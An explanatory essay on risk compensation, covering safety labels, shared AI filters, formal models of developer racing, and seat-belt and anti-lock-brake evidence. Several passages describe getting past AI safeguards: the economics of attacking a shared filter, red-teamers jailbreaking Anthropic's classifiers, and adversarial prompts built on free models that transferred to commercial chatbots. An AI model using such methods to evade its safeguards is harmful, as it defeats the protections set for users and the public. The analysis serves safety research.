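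In 2023, Google's Chrome browser replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon, after the company's 2021 research found that only 11% of participants understood exactly what the padlock meant. By then over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. Encryption still protected people's data without the icon. A company with a good AI filter could likewise keep the filter and drop a badge that customers misread.

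### What people infer from a missing warning

A warning on some items can also make people trust the items without one. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with news headlines. A reader who sees "disputed" on some false stories may assume that fact-checkers have checked and approved the rest, when nobody has looked at most of them. This inference is partly reasonable by Bayes' rule, because if there is any chance that someone checked a headline, the absence of a warning is at least slight evidence that it is true.

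In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw warnings on six randomly chosen false headlines. False headlines scored 0.220 out of 1 for perceived accuracy in the group without warnings. In the other group, they scored 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one. The increase for false headlines without a warning was small, but when the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

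The second experiment used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture. In it, 1,568 people who shared political content online said which headlines they would consider sharing.

| False headlines | Share that people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No warnings anywhere | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, among others stamped "FALSE" | 36.2% |

The warnings still reduced average willingness to share false headlines, from 29.8% to about 21%, because three-quarters of those headlines carried one. If the effects on labelled and unlabelled headlines stayed the same size, the average would rise above 29.8% once fact-checkers labelled fewer than about a third of false headlines, as may well happen on a real social network. But readers who knew how little had been checked should also read less into a missing warning, so the true threshold is probably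 lower.

A third group saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines and "FALSE" stamps on most of the false ones. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, presumably because people could now tell that unstamped headlines hadn't been checked.

This remedy works only if the positive labels are accurate. Safety Nudges, a browser tool that checks chatbot conversations for problems such as overconfidence and flattery, marks each reply either with the issues it found or with a notice that it found none. Users can therefore tell whether the tool checked a reply. But when it misses a false claim, the claim appears with a notice that users could mistake for approval.

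### Whether safety labels make people rely on AI more

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave that tool to 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour in any discernible way. People who see a notice that a reply has no issues might check less for themselves, but the study was not designed to measure that.

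*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, a preregistered experiment in which 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser should invest. Each person had one of four advisers: an AI with no label, an AI certified by TÜV (an organisation known in Germany for car inspections), an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human.

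| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.30 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the three AI advisers, but people with the verified adviser felt they understood it significantly better than people with the unlabelled one did. That could become a problem if it made them more confident in their own judgment.

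This is evidence against the simple claim that a seal makes people entrust more to an AI. However, the money was imaginary, and the description of the certified adviser warned participants that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Few commercial badges come with such a warning, and without it participants might have entrusted more money to the certified adviser.

Earlier research is divided on whether labels and seals raise trust. Tausch and colleagues cite two studies in which labels had no effect on trust and another in which seals raised trust in online shops. They also describe an older experiment in which a seal for business and security practices led shoppers to expect better products, though the seal did not cover product quality. TRUSTe's users may have made the same mistake.

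People's opinions of labels are a poor guide to their behavior. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), most comments about trust in labels were positive, and in an earlier survey, about 71% of investors with experience of automated advisers said certification was very important in choosing a financial adviser. But in the German experiment, certification had no significant effect. Warnings show a similar gap. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

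People may also fail to use a safeguard that depends on them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries without further checking, although the interface let them check. The study had no comparison group without that option, so it cannot show that the option made anyone careless. But a vendor can truthfully advertise human oversight even when a third of users don't intend to check the output.

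Visible controls may matter more for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) tried an agent called OpenClaw, and 18 of them rated it riskier than an ordinary chatbot. They still said they were very willing to use it in future with safeguards, and they especially wanted it to ask for approval before important actions. This suggests that safeguards could increase use, but the study measured intentions, not later use. More use is harmful only if the safeguards are worse than people think or if the added use causes more harm than the safeguards prevent.

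The recent experiments give little support to the idea that a label alone makes people rely much more on AI. The older evidence on seals and padlocks shows that people misread such signals and that untrustworthy sites obtain them. False assurance causes harm only when an untrustworthy site has the signal, people misread it, and the misreading changes what they do.

### When a shared safeguard is worth attacking

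Suppose an attacker must spend 500,000 to find a weakness in a filter and will gain 300 from each firm that uses the filter. If 1,000 firms use it, the attack earns 300,000 and loses money. The attack becomes profitable at 1,667 firms, and at 10,000 firms it earns 3 million, a profit of 2.5 million.

How much of that incentive comes from sharing depends on what the firms would have used instead. If each had its own filter that cost 1,000 to defeat, an attacker who gained 300 per firm would attack none of them, and sharing would have created the whole incentive. But many small firms would build poor filters. If each cost only 100 to defeat, the attacker could make 200 from every firm, or 2 million in total. The shared filter would then add only 500,000 to what the attacker could earn by defeating the separate filters.

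Firms that share a filter can also share the cost of defending it. If 10,000 firms contribute 100 each, they have 1 million to spend on testing, repairs and rewards for people who report weaknesses. If this spending raises the cost of a successful attack from 500,000 to 5 million, an attacker who stood to gain 3 million would instead lose 2 million, and would have no financial reason to try.

So popularity is dangerous only if the cost of an attack rises more slowly than the gain. In this example, when the number of firms rises tenfold, the cost must rise at least sixfold to remove the profit. If it rose only with the square root of the number of firms, it would reach about 1.6 million and the attack would still be profitable. Pooling money for defence also requires someone to collect it. A free filter earns no fees, and each firm that uses it can hope that others will pay to defend it.

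Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers, the filters built from written rules, show roughly what a well-funded defence can achieve. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version, and none found a general way past it, although that version also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public in February 2025. Within about a week, four participants got it to answer all eight forbidden questions, one of them using a single general method. The participants were competing for prizes under rules, so the results don't show how much time or money a criminal would spend, but they suggest that a strong filter makes an attack harder without making it impossible.

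Fast repairs also reduce the attacker's profit. If the developer notices the attack and fixes the filter after the attacker has reached 5% of the 10,000 firms, the attack earns only 150,000. A developer that runs the filter as a service can repair it for every customer at once, but one that publishes it for download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, cannot change the copies that other people run. Some of those copies will remain vulnerable long after a better version comes out.

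### Failing together

A shared safeguard can fail everywhere at once even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to a program that protects computers from intruders. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted service at airlines, hospitals and banks. The program was not an AI safeguard, but the case shows how a tool that each customer bought to reduce its own risk can expose them all to the same accident.

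Sharing a filter can make firms fail together without necessarily making failures more common. Suppose ten firms use filters that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month. On average, 0.1 firms have a failure each month, whether they share one filter or use ten independent ones. If they share one, there is a 1% chance that all ten firms fail at once. If the filters are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one fails but practically no chance that all ten do.

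Whether shared or independent safeguards are safer therefore depends on the harm. If ten hospitals all lose their monitoring systems on the same day, patients have nowhere else to go, so independent systems are better. Someone looking for help with a weapon needs only one chatbot to answer, so ten independent filters give them more chances to succeed than one shared filter of the same quality.

Filters from different companies may be less independent than they look. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often several AI systems fail the same person. They divided this rate by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, 1% of people will be failed by both. If 5% are actually failed by both, the ratio is 5. Training systems on the same data reliably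 raised this ratio. When systems used the same underlying model, the result depended on how developers had adapted it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The paper covers ordinary mistakes, not attacks on safeguards, but many filters are themselves language models, so a firm that buys a second filter from another company may get less extra protection than it expects.

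The best-documented example of AI safeguards failing together under attack dates from 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues found that prompts they had developed against freely available models also got past the refusals of commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They suggested that the prompts worked well on OpenAI's models partly because one of the free models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Because such prompts can work across models, an attacker could develop them on a free model without the commercial companies noticing.

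The attack got Anthropic's Claude 2 to comply with only about 2% of the harmful requests, while some other models complied with around half or more. A business using Claude 2 would have been fairly well protected from this attack, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and didn't care which chatbot it came from could have used another one.

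## Models of how a safety gain leads to more risk

Risk compensation can occur without an attacker or a misled customer. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard halved the accident rate, but accidents returned to their old level once use had doubled. Several formal models explain why people might choose to double their use, though their predictions differ on how much of the safety gain remains.

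### A single developer

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, describes one AI developer that decides how far to push its technology after other people have done some safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe, or "survival", is

exp(−C/S)

where S is the amount of safety work, C is exposure, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. With zero exposure, survival is certain. More exposure lowers it and more safety work raises it.

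The developer values a catastrophe at zero. If there is no catastrophe it gets C + k, where k is how much better it considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses the exposure that maximises

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Trammell measures exposure (C) by its value to the developer, so each extra unit of C brings one extra unit of benefit. Zero exposure can mean the most capable AI that carries no risk of catastrophe, not necessarily no AI at all. Trammell explained this to a reader who pointed out that some useful applications are harmless.

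A small increase in exposure gives the developer a little more if all goes well. It also lowers survival in the proportion 1/S, which endangers everything the developer stands to keep, C + k. The developer stops when the gain and the loss are equal:

1 = (C + k)/S, so C = S − k

If S is below k, any exposure loses the developer more than it gains, so the developer chooses none. Once S exceeds k, survival is exp(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises if k is positive.

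If k = 1, each doubling of safety work from S = 1 to S = 4 makes a catastrophe more likely. At S = 1 the developer takes no risk and the probability of survival is 1. At S = 2 it chooses an exposure of 1 and the probability falls to 0.61. At S = 4 it chooses an exposure of 3 and the probability falls to 0.47.

The developer's choice is rational. Its expected benefit rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, because the extra value of the technology outweighs the extra danger. People who share the danger but not the benefits would not consider the extra danger worthwhile.

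Trammell explains the result in terms of prices. A developer "buys" exposure by giving up some chance of survival, and safety work lowers that price. Similarly, if a government funds better farming that makes carrots cheaper, shoppers will buy more carrots but may buy fewer potatoes. Trammell's historical example is flying. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash.

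### Partial, full and more than full offset

The value of k determines how much of a safety gain disappears. The table shows the effect of doubling safety work from S = 2 to S = 4.

| Value of k | Exposure before and after | Risk before | Risk after, if exposure stayed the same | Risk after, with the new exposure | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then 3 | 39% | 22% | 53% | 178% |
| 0 | 2, then 4 | 63% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
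| −1 | 3, then 5 | 78% | 53% | 71% | 75% |

With k = 1, the safety work alone would lower the risk of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, but the developer's response raises it by 31 points, or 178% of the gain. With k = 0, the two effects cancel exactly, and the probability of survival stays at 1/e, or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. Part of the gain remains only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers a world without AI worse than a catastrophe. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical.

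The exact formula for survival matters less than how widely a safeguard works. If survival were 1 − (C/S)², a developer with k = 0 would keep it at two-thirds for any S. In both formulas, doubling S lets the developer double exposure at the same risk. A safeguard that works only on modest systems doesn't allow this. Suppose again that k = 1 and S = 2, so the developer chooses an exposure of 1. A new safeguard then doubles S, but only for systems up to that exposure. More ambitious systems are as dangerous as before, so the developer keeps its exposure at 1. The risk falls from 39% to 22%, with no offset.

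### Why the curve turns up again

The calculations so far put no limit on exposure. In practice, adding capability eventually costs more than it earns, even if the capability is perfectly safe. Suppose exposure cannot usefully exceed 3 and k is still 1.

| Safety work S | Exposure, no limit | Survival, no limit | Exposure, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
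| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, survival falls as safety work increases to S = 4, where the developer reaches the limit, and then rises because the developer has no use for more exposure. Survival returns to its S = 2 level only at S = 6. Flying seems to have followed the same path. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, since passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot.

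The sharp turn at S = 4 is artificial, as Trammell acknowledges. A developer near its limit would probably still respond a little to a safer technology. Still, a large offset requires that developers are holding back for safety's sake and would gain a lot by stopping. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger keeps most people away. Trammell expects that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

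Trammell thinks that added risk-taking usually offsets only part of a safety gain, because many activities are near their limit and because people take time to respond. Risk is lower until they do. The delay also makes the offset hard to detect, since a researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a safety method cannot tell what developers will do with it later.

The model also omits the developer's own safety work. If outsiders do more of it, the developer may do less, which economists call crowding out. A similar problem may arise between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, plausibly because the creator relies on the specialist to do work it would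 otherwise have done itself. In this model, suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance.

### Whether developers are holding back

One reader of Trammell's post objected that AI developers showed little restraint and might never show much. If they are already going as fast as they can, a safeguard cannot make them go faster, so safety work reduces risk. The reader added that much technical safety research helps people form a shared view of the dangers, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company will go ahead alone.

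Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but saw a good chance of that changing. Systems then were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so companies gave up little by being careful. If a future system offered enormous benefits but carried a large risk, a developer might hold back a great deal, and a safeguard could then lead to a much larger increase in exposure to that risk.

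There are signs of such a change. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival AI companies, soon expressed support. The companies may not follow through, but if they do slow down because of the danger, the condition for a large offset will be closer to holding than it was in 2024.

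### Overestimating a safeguard

Now suppose the developer believes its safeguards are twice as effective as they are. With k = 1, it chooses an exposure of 2S − 1 instead of S − 1. This lowers survival from 0.61 to 0.22 at S = 2, and from 0.47 to 0.17 at S = 4. Survival still falls as safety work increases, as it does for a developer that knows exactly how well its safeguards work, but it is much lower throughout.

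A developer might also misjudge a single safeguard. Suppose a new filter raises S from 2 to 2.5. If the developer assesses the filter accurately, survival falls from 0.61 to 0.55. If the developer thinks S has risen to 4, survival falls to 0.30. But if S does rise to 4 and the developer doesn't notice, exposure stays at 1 and survival rises to 0.78. Risk compensation therefore doesn't require mistaken beliefs, but they can make it stronger or weaker.

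False assurance increases risk most among developers who would otherwise be cautious. In the version of the model with a limit of 3, a developer at S = 8 has already reached the limit. If an inflated audit result leads it to believe that S is 16, it still has no use for more exposure, so the risk stays the same.

Overconfidence can also reduce spending on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer that underestimates how much computing power a given level of safety requires may underinvest in safety. In Trammell's model, an overconfident developer deploys too much, and a developer could make both mistakes.

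Even a larger safety budget may not help if performance grows with it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, multiplying both budgets by c multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by

c^(α − θβ)

where α is how strongly safety responds to computing power, β is how strongly performance responds, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling both budgets cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 30%. If θ is 0.5, it raises them by about 19%. The model assumes that developers know one another's beliefs, and that none can enter or leave the competition.

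### Rivals and the performance boundary

A company with competitors may take more risk than it would alone, because the customers it turns away will go elsewhere. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which companies choose between safer systems and more capable ones. A safety breakthrough makes every system safer at a given level of performance, so companies can offer more performance at the old level of risk.

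Suppose two companies can each sell a basic system with a 4% risk of disaster or an advanced one with an 8% risk. Neither will accept more than 4%, so both sell the basic system. A breakthrough then halves the risks to 2% and 4%. The advanced system is now within their limit, and a company that refuses to sell it will lose customers to the other. Both switch, so the risk stays at 4% instead of falling to the 2% it would have been with the basic system.

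If the companies had been willing to accept an 8% risk from the start, they would already have been selling the advanced system. If a still better system were prohibitively expensive, the same breakthrough would then have its full effect, cutting their risk from 8% to 4%. The highest performance companies can practically reach is the model's performance boundary. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. Careful companies have more room to respond by raising performance, so only very large improvements are sure to make them safer.

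The boundary could move if a breakthrough led researchers to develop technologies that raise the highest achievable performance, and some compensation would follow. The model does not include this possibility, but Modeling Cooperation expects this compensation to be smaller than when companies operate well below the boundary.

Modeling Cooperation also differs from Trammell in considering it highly unlikely that a safety gain would end up increasing risk. In its model, this can happen only if the improvement works at every level of performance and companies' chances of winning follow a particular formula. Trammell's simple model assumes the first condition, since S protects systems of every size. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether real safeguards meet that condition. Few are likely to work equally well on today's chatbots and on much more capable systems, which favours Modeling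 Cooperation's view.

Competition also changes the meaning of k. A developer that holds back does not preserve a world without AI if its rival goes ahead, so restraint is worth less to it. In Trammell's formula, a lower k means a higher level of risk but a smaller offset, as the first table showed. Racing could therefore make both AI more dangerous and safety work more useful. But racing can also make offsets larger, because being slightly faster can decide who wins, which gives each competitor much more to gain from extra exposure. Trammell suggests this as a reason why offsets seem larger in motor racing than in ordinary driving.

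### Two states in a race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, applies this reasoning to states competing for a military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is perfectly safe. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's utility by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

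In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state starts a level ahead. The outcome depends on the chance that deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20%, both states can hold back while one is ahead. If the other catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can still hold back, but both deploy the most powerful version if it catches up.
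- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

If researchers cut this chance from 21% to 16%, the probability that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, given the other numbers in the example. Even a cut to 5%, the smallest value the example allows, would leave the risk of disaster slightly above 5%. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous outcome possible, so the original risk could have been higher than 4%.

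Greater enmity between states makes the race more dangerous, but it also reduces how much extra risk-taking offsets a safety improvement. If losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, states deploy their most powerful technology even when it is very risky, so they have less restraint to abandon when safety improves. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website accordingly limits the claim about compensation to competitors that are "not deploying the riskiest technologies".

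The main results also hold with more than two states, or when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But the model assumes that research has no cost and proceeds at a fixed speed, so a state cannot respond to a safety improvement by speeding up its research. It also assumes that each state knows exactly how advanced its rival is, and that both consider a disaster worse than defeat.

### Faster safety progress and a lower hazard

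Fudenberg and Koh distinguish two ways of making AI safer that have opposite effects on restraint. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop, from a speed of 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safe level of capability rises at a speed of g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below that level. If it goes above, both companies face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster ends both businesses.

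Some safety research raises g by making more advanced systems safe. Other safeguards lower the hazard from systems already past the safe level, for example by catching some of their failures.

A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate a and shrinks with its rival's at rate b, where a is larger than b. If both race, their profits grow at a − b. If both keep to the safe level, profits grow at only g(a − b). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to profit growth, at the price of the hazard. With a constant hazard, joint restraint is worth at least as much as joint racing when

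hazard ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

Suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and g = 0.5, with time in years. The cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. At a hazard of 0.06, the companies can sustain joint restraint permanently. If a safeguard cuts the hazard to 0.04, they no longer can, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does. The chance of disaster within ten years then rises from zero to 33%. If g rises to 0.7 instead, the cutoff falls to 0.03, and restraint is possible even at a hazard of 0.04.

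Restraint at a hazard of 0.06 is possible but not certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)a, which is 0.15 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Between the two cutoffs, restraint and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by departing from the pattern alone. A company that expects its rival to race will race too. The companies might therefore already have been racing at a hazard of 0.06, with a 45% chance of disaster over ten years. In that case, the safeguard that cut the hazard to 0.04 would have helped.

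Below the lower cutoff, the companies might still slow down temporarily, perhaps by taking turns. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out only if the companies discount future profits heavily enough, which with these numbers means at a rate above 126% a year.

If the hazard grows as capability moves further above the safe level, faster safety progress (a higher g) makes racing less profitable but also less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress still favours restraint, as long as the hazard does not grow at an increasing rate. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the safe level, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop capability.

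A single jump in the safe level has a different result. Companies following the restraint strategy race until they reach the new level, then slow down again. They use the whole improvement to build more capable systems, but this adds no danger because everything they build is safe, so the extra exposure is the benefit of the safety work.

Restraint is harder to sustain when companies see each other's progress only at deployment, because one of them can build up a hidden lead. Suppose the companies in the example discount profits at 20% a year and the hazard is 0.06. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can last only if the delay between development and deployment is under about eight months. A verification tool that reveals internal progress sooner could therefore increase restraint, unlike a safeguard that only lowers the hazard.

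The model's main limitation is its assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed that the companies cannot influence. It also assumes that they know exactly where the safe level is. A company that overestimated that level would think it was holding back while running a real risk.

### A shared danger and a private prize

The developer in Trammell's model bears the full loss to its own interests from any catastrophe it causes. When there are several developers, each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of this effect for three companies racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It estimates that the racing companies take 18 months, and that a common rule maximising their joint interests would extend this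 to 69 months and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

Most of the difference in speed comes from the contest for commercial leadership, so making development safer doesn't remove the reason to race. In the model, the companies initially use 5% of their computing power for safety research. Requiring all of them to use 25% would still leave a risk of 53.6%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model they have as much to gain from racing as before.

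A risk of 53.6% is still much lower than 75%, so safety work helps in this case, though far less than slowing down would. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of any company's real prospects. Gan also assumes that each company divides its computing power the same way throughout the race, so no company can slow down or speed up in response to events.

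### Whether people behave like the models

In most of these models, developers weigh the danger against the benefits, so a change in the danger alters what they do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) casts some doubt on this. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also increased a player's own chance of a setback if they won or drew the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

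Participants chose unsafe development at least as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices, but they were more likely to take risks if their rival had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

If AI companies behaved in this way, a moderate fall in the hazard would hardly change their conduct, and most of the safety gain would survive. But 60% and 90% are both high risks, so comparing them gives little evidence of what happens when a risk becomes small. Players facing a maximum of 60% or 90% did make somewhat fewer unsafe choices in later rounds than those facing 10%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The findings about rivals came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, and the players risked only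 their own winnings, not a disaster for everyone.

Real developers may also not make the trade-offs that the models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that how much a safety measure reduces usefulness may account for less than half of its political feasibility. If a company adopts or rejects safeguards mainly for political reasons, a model in which it balances safety against usefulness will predict its response poorly. The company might leave exposure unchanged after a large safety gain, or raise it after a trivial one that satisfied its critics.

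## Evidence on how people and companies respond to added safety

Researchers have been measuring risk compensation in cars for half a century, but they have only a few months of data on it with AI agents. The most detailed figures on agents come from a company that sells an AI agent.

### Car rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, tougher windscreens and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1975 that these rules had not reduced total road deaths, because fewer deaths inside cars were offset by more deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists. According to the economist David Henderson on Econlib, Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash.

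That would be a full offset. Economists still call risk compensation the Peltzman effect. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He was more cautious about the cause. The abstract of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

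Robertson (1977) pointed out in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had worked from trends in published death figures. Such trends can't show whether the cars that hit pedestrians had the new equipment. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records that do show this, covering 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars that met the federal standards had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on better data and found little or no offset.

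In the most influential test, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) followed all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly all of them passed a seat-belt law during that period, at different times. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belts make drivers careless, the harm should appear among people outside cars.

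Cohen and Einav found that when seat belt use rose, the effect on deaths among people outside cars was too small to distinguish from zero, while deaths inside cars fell by about 0.13% for each 1% rise in belt use. They compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. In the simplest comparison, more people outside cars died where more drivers wore belts, but people also buckle up more when the roads are dangerous, which produces the same pattern even if belts don't make drivers careless.

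Higher belt use could still increase deaths outside cars by an amount too small to detect. Within the margin of error, those deaths could rise by up to about 0.2% for each 1% rise in belt use. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside them, so a 1% rise in belt use would save about 47 people in cars and kill at most about 10 others, cancelling up to about a fifth of the gain.

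This sum leaves out any deaths of people in cars caused by added carelessness, because the 47 is what remains after subtracting them. There may have been some. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. Careless driving could explain part of the difference, but so could an overestimate by the government.

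*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. In most versions of the analysis, deaths outside cars did not change. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement. Some drivers may therefore have responded to the laws by taking more risks, but not nearly enough to cancel out the drop in deaths in cars.

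All these studies measure deaths but not what drivers gain. At the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, Henderson argued that driving more intensely is a benefit because it saves time. Pedestrians who bear the added danger get none of that benefit.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. Few cars had them in the early 1980s, which let researchers in Munich randomly assign taxi drivers to cabs with or without them. Random assignment matters because cautious people may otherwise choose the safer car. The researchers recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

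*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the trial, which tested an extreme form of risk compensation called risk homeostasis. According to this theory, people adjust their behaviour to return to a fixed level of risk that they accept, so better brakes don't make them safer in the long run. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions. These findings show how drivers can offset a safety gain, but they don't measure how much of the gain was offset.

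Taxi drivers elsewhere behaved similarly. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* reports that, on the way to an airport, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely than taxis without them. They did not drive faster, though heavy traffic may have prevented it.

In American crash records, the safety benefit of anti-lock brakes seemed to be almost fully offset. On wet roads, cars with the brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes involving other vehicles, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Drivers might have been going faster because they trusted the brakes. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) tested this for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. They measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser and used the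 licence plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another study, NHTSA lent people cars fitted with instruments for two months, with the anti-lock system working in only one of those months. Whether the system was working made no significant difference to how they drove.

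Mazzae and colleagues concluded that risk compensation did not explain the extra crashes. Another possible explanation was that drivers steer violently in an emergency, which has little effect when the wheels are locked but can take a car with anti-lock brakes off the road. In track and simulator tests, drivers did steer too hard, but few left the road as a result. A study of newer crash data, published in 2000, found that anti-lock brakes seemed to reduce run-off-road crashes after all. When a safeguard prevents fewer accidents than its makers expected, the shortfall is therefore weak evidence of risk compensation unless someone has also measured a change in behaviour.

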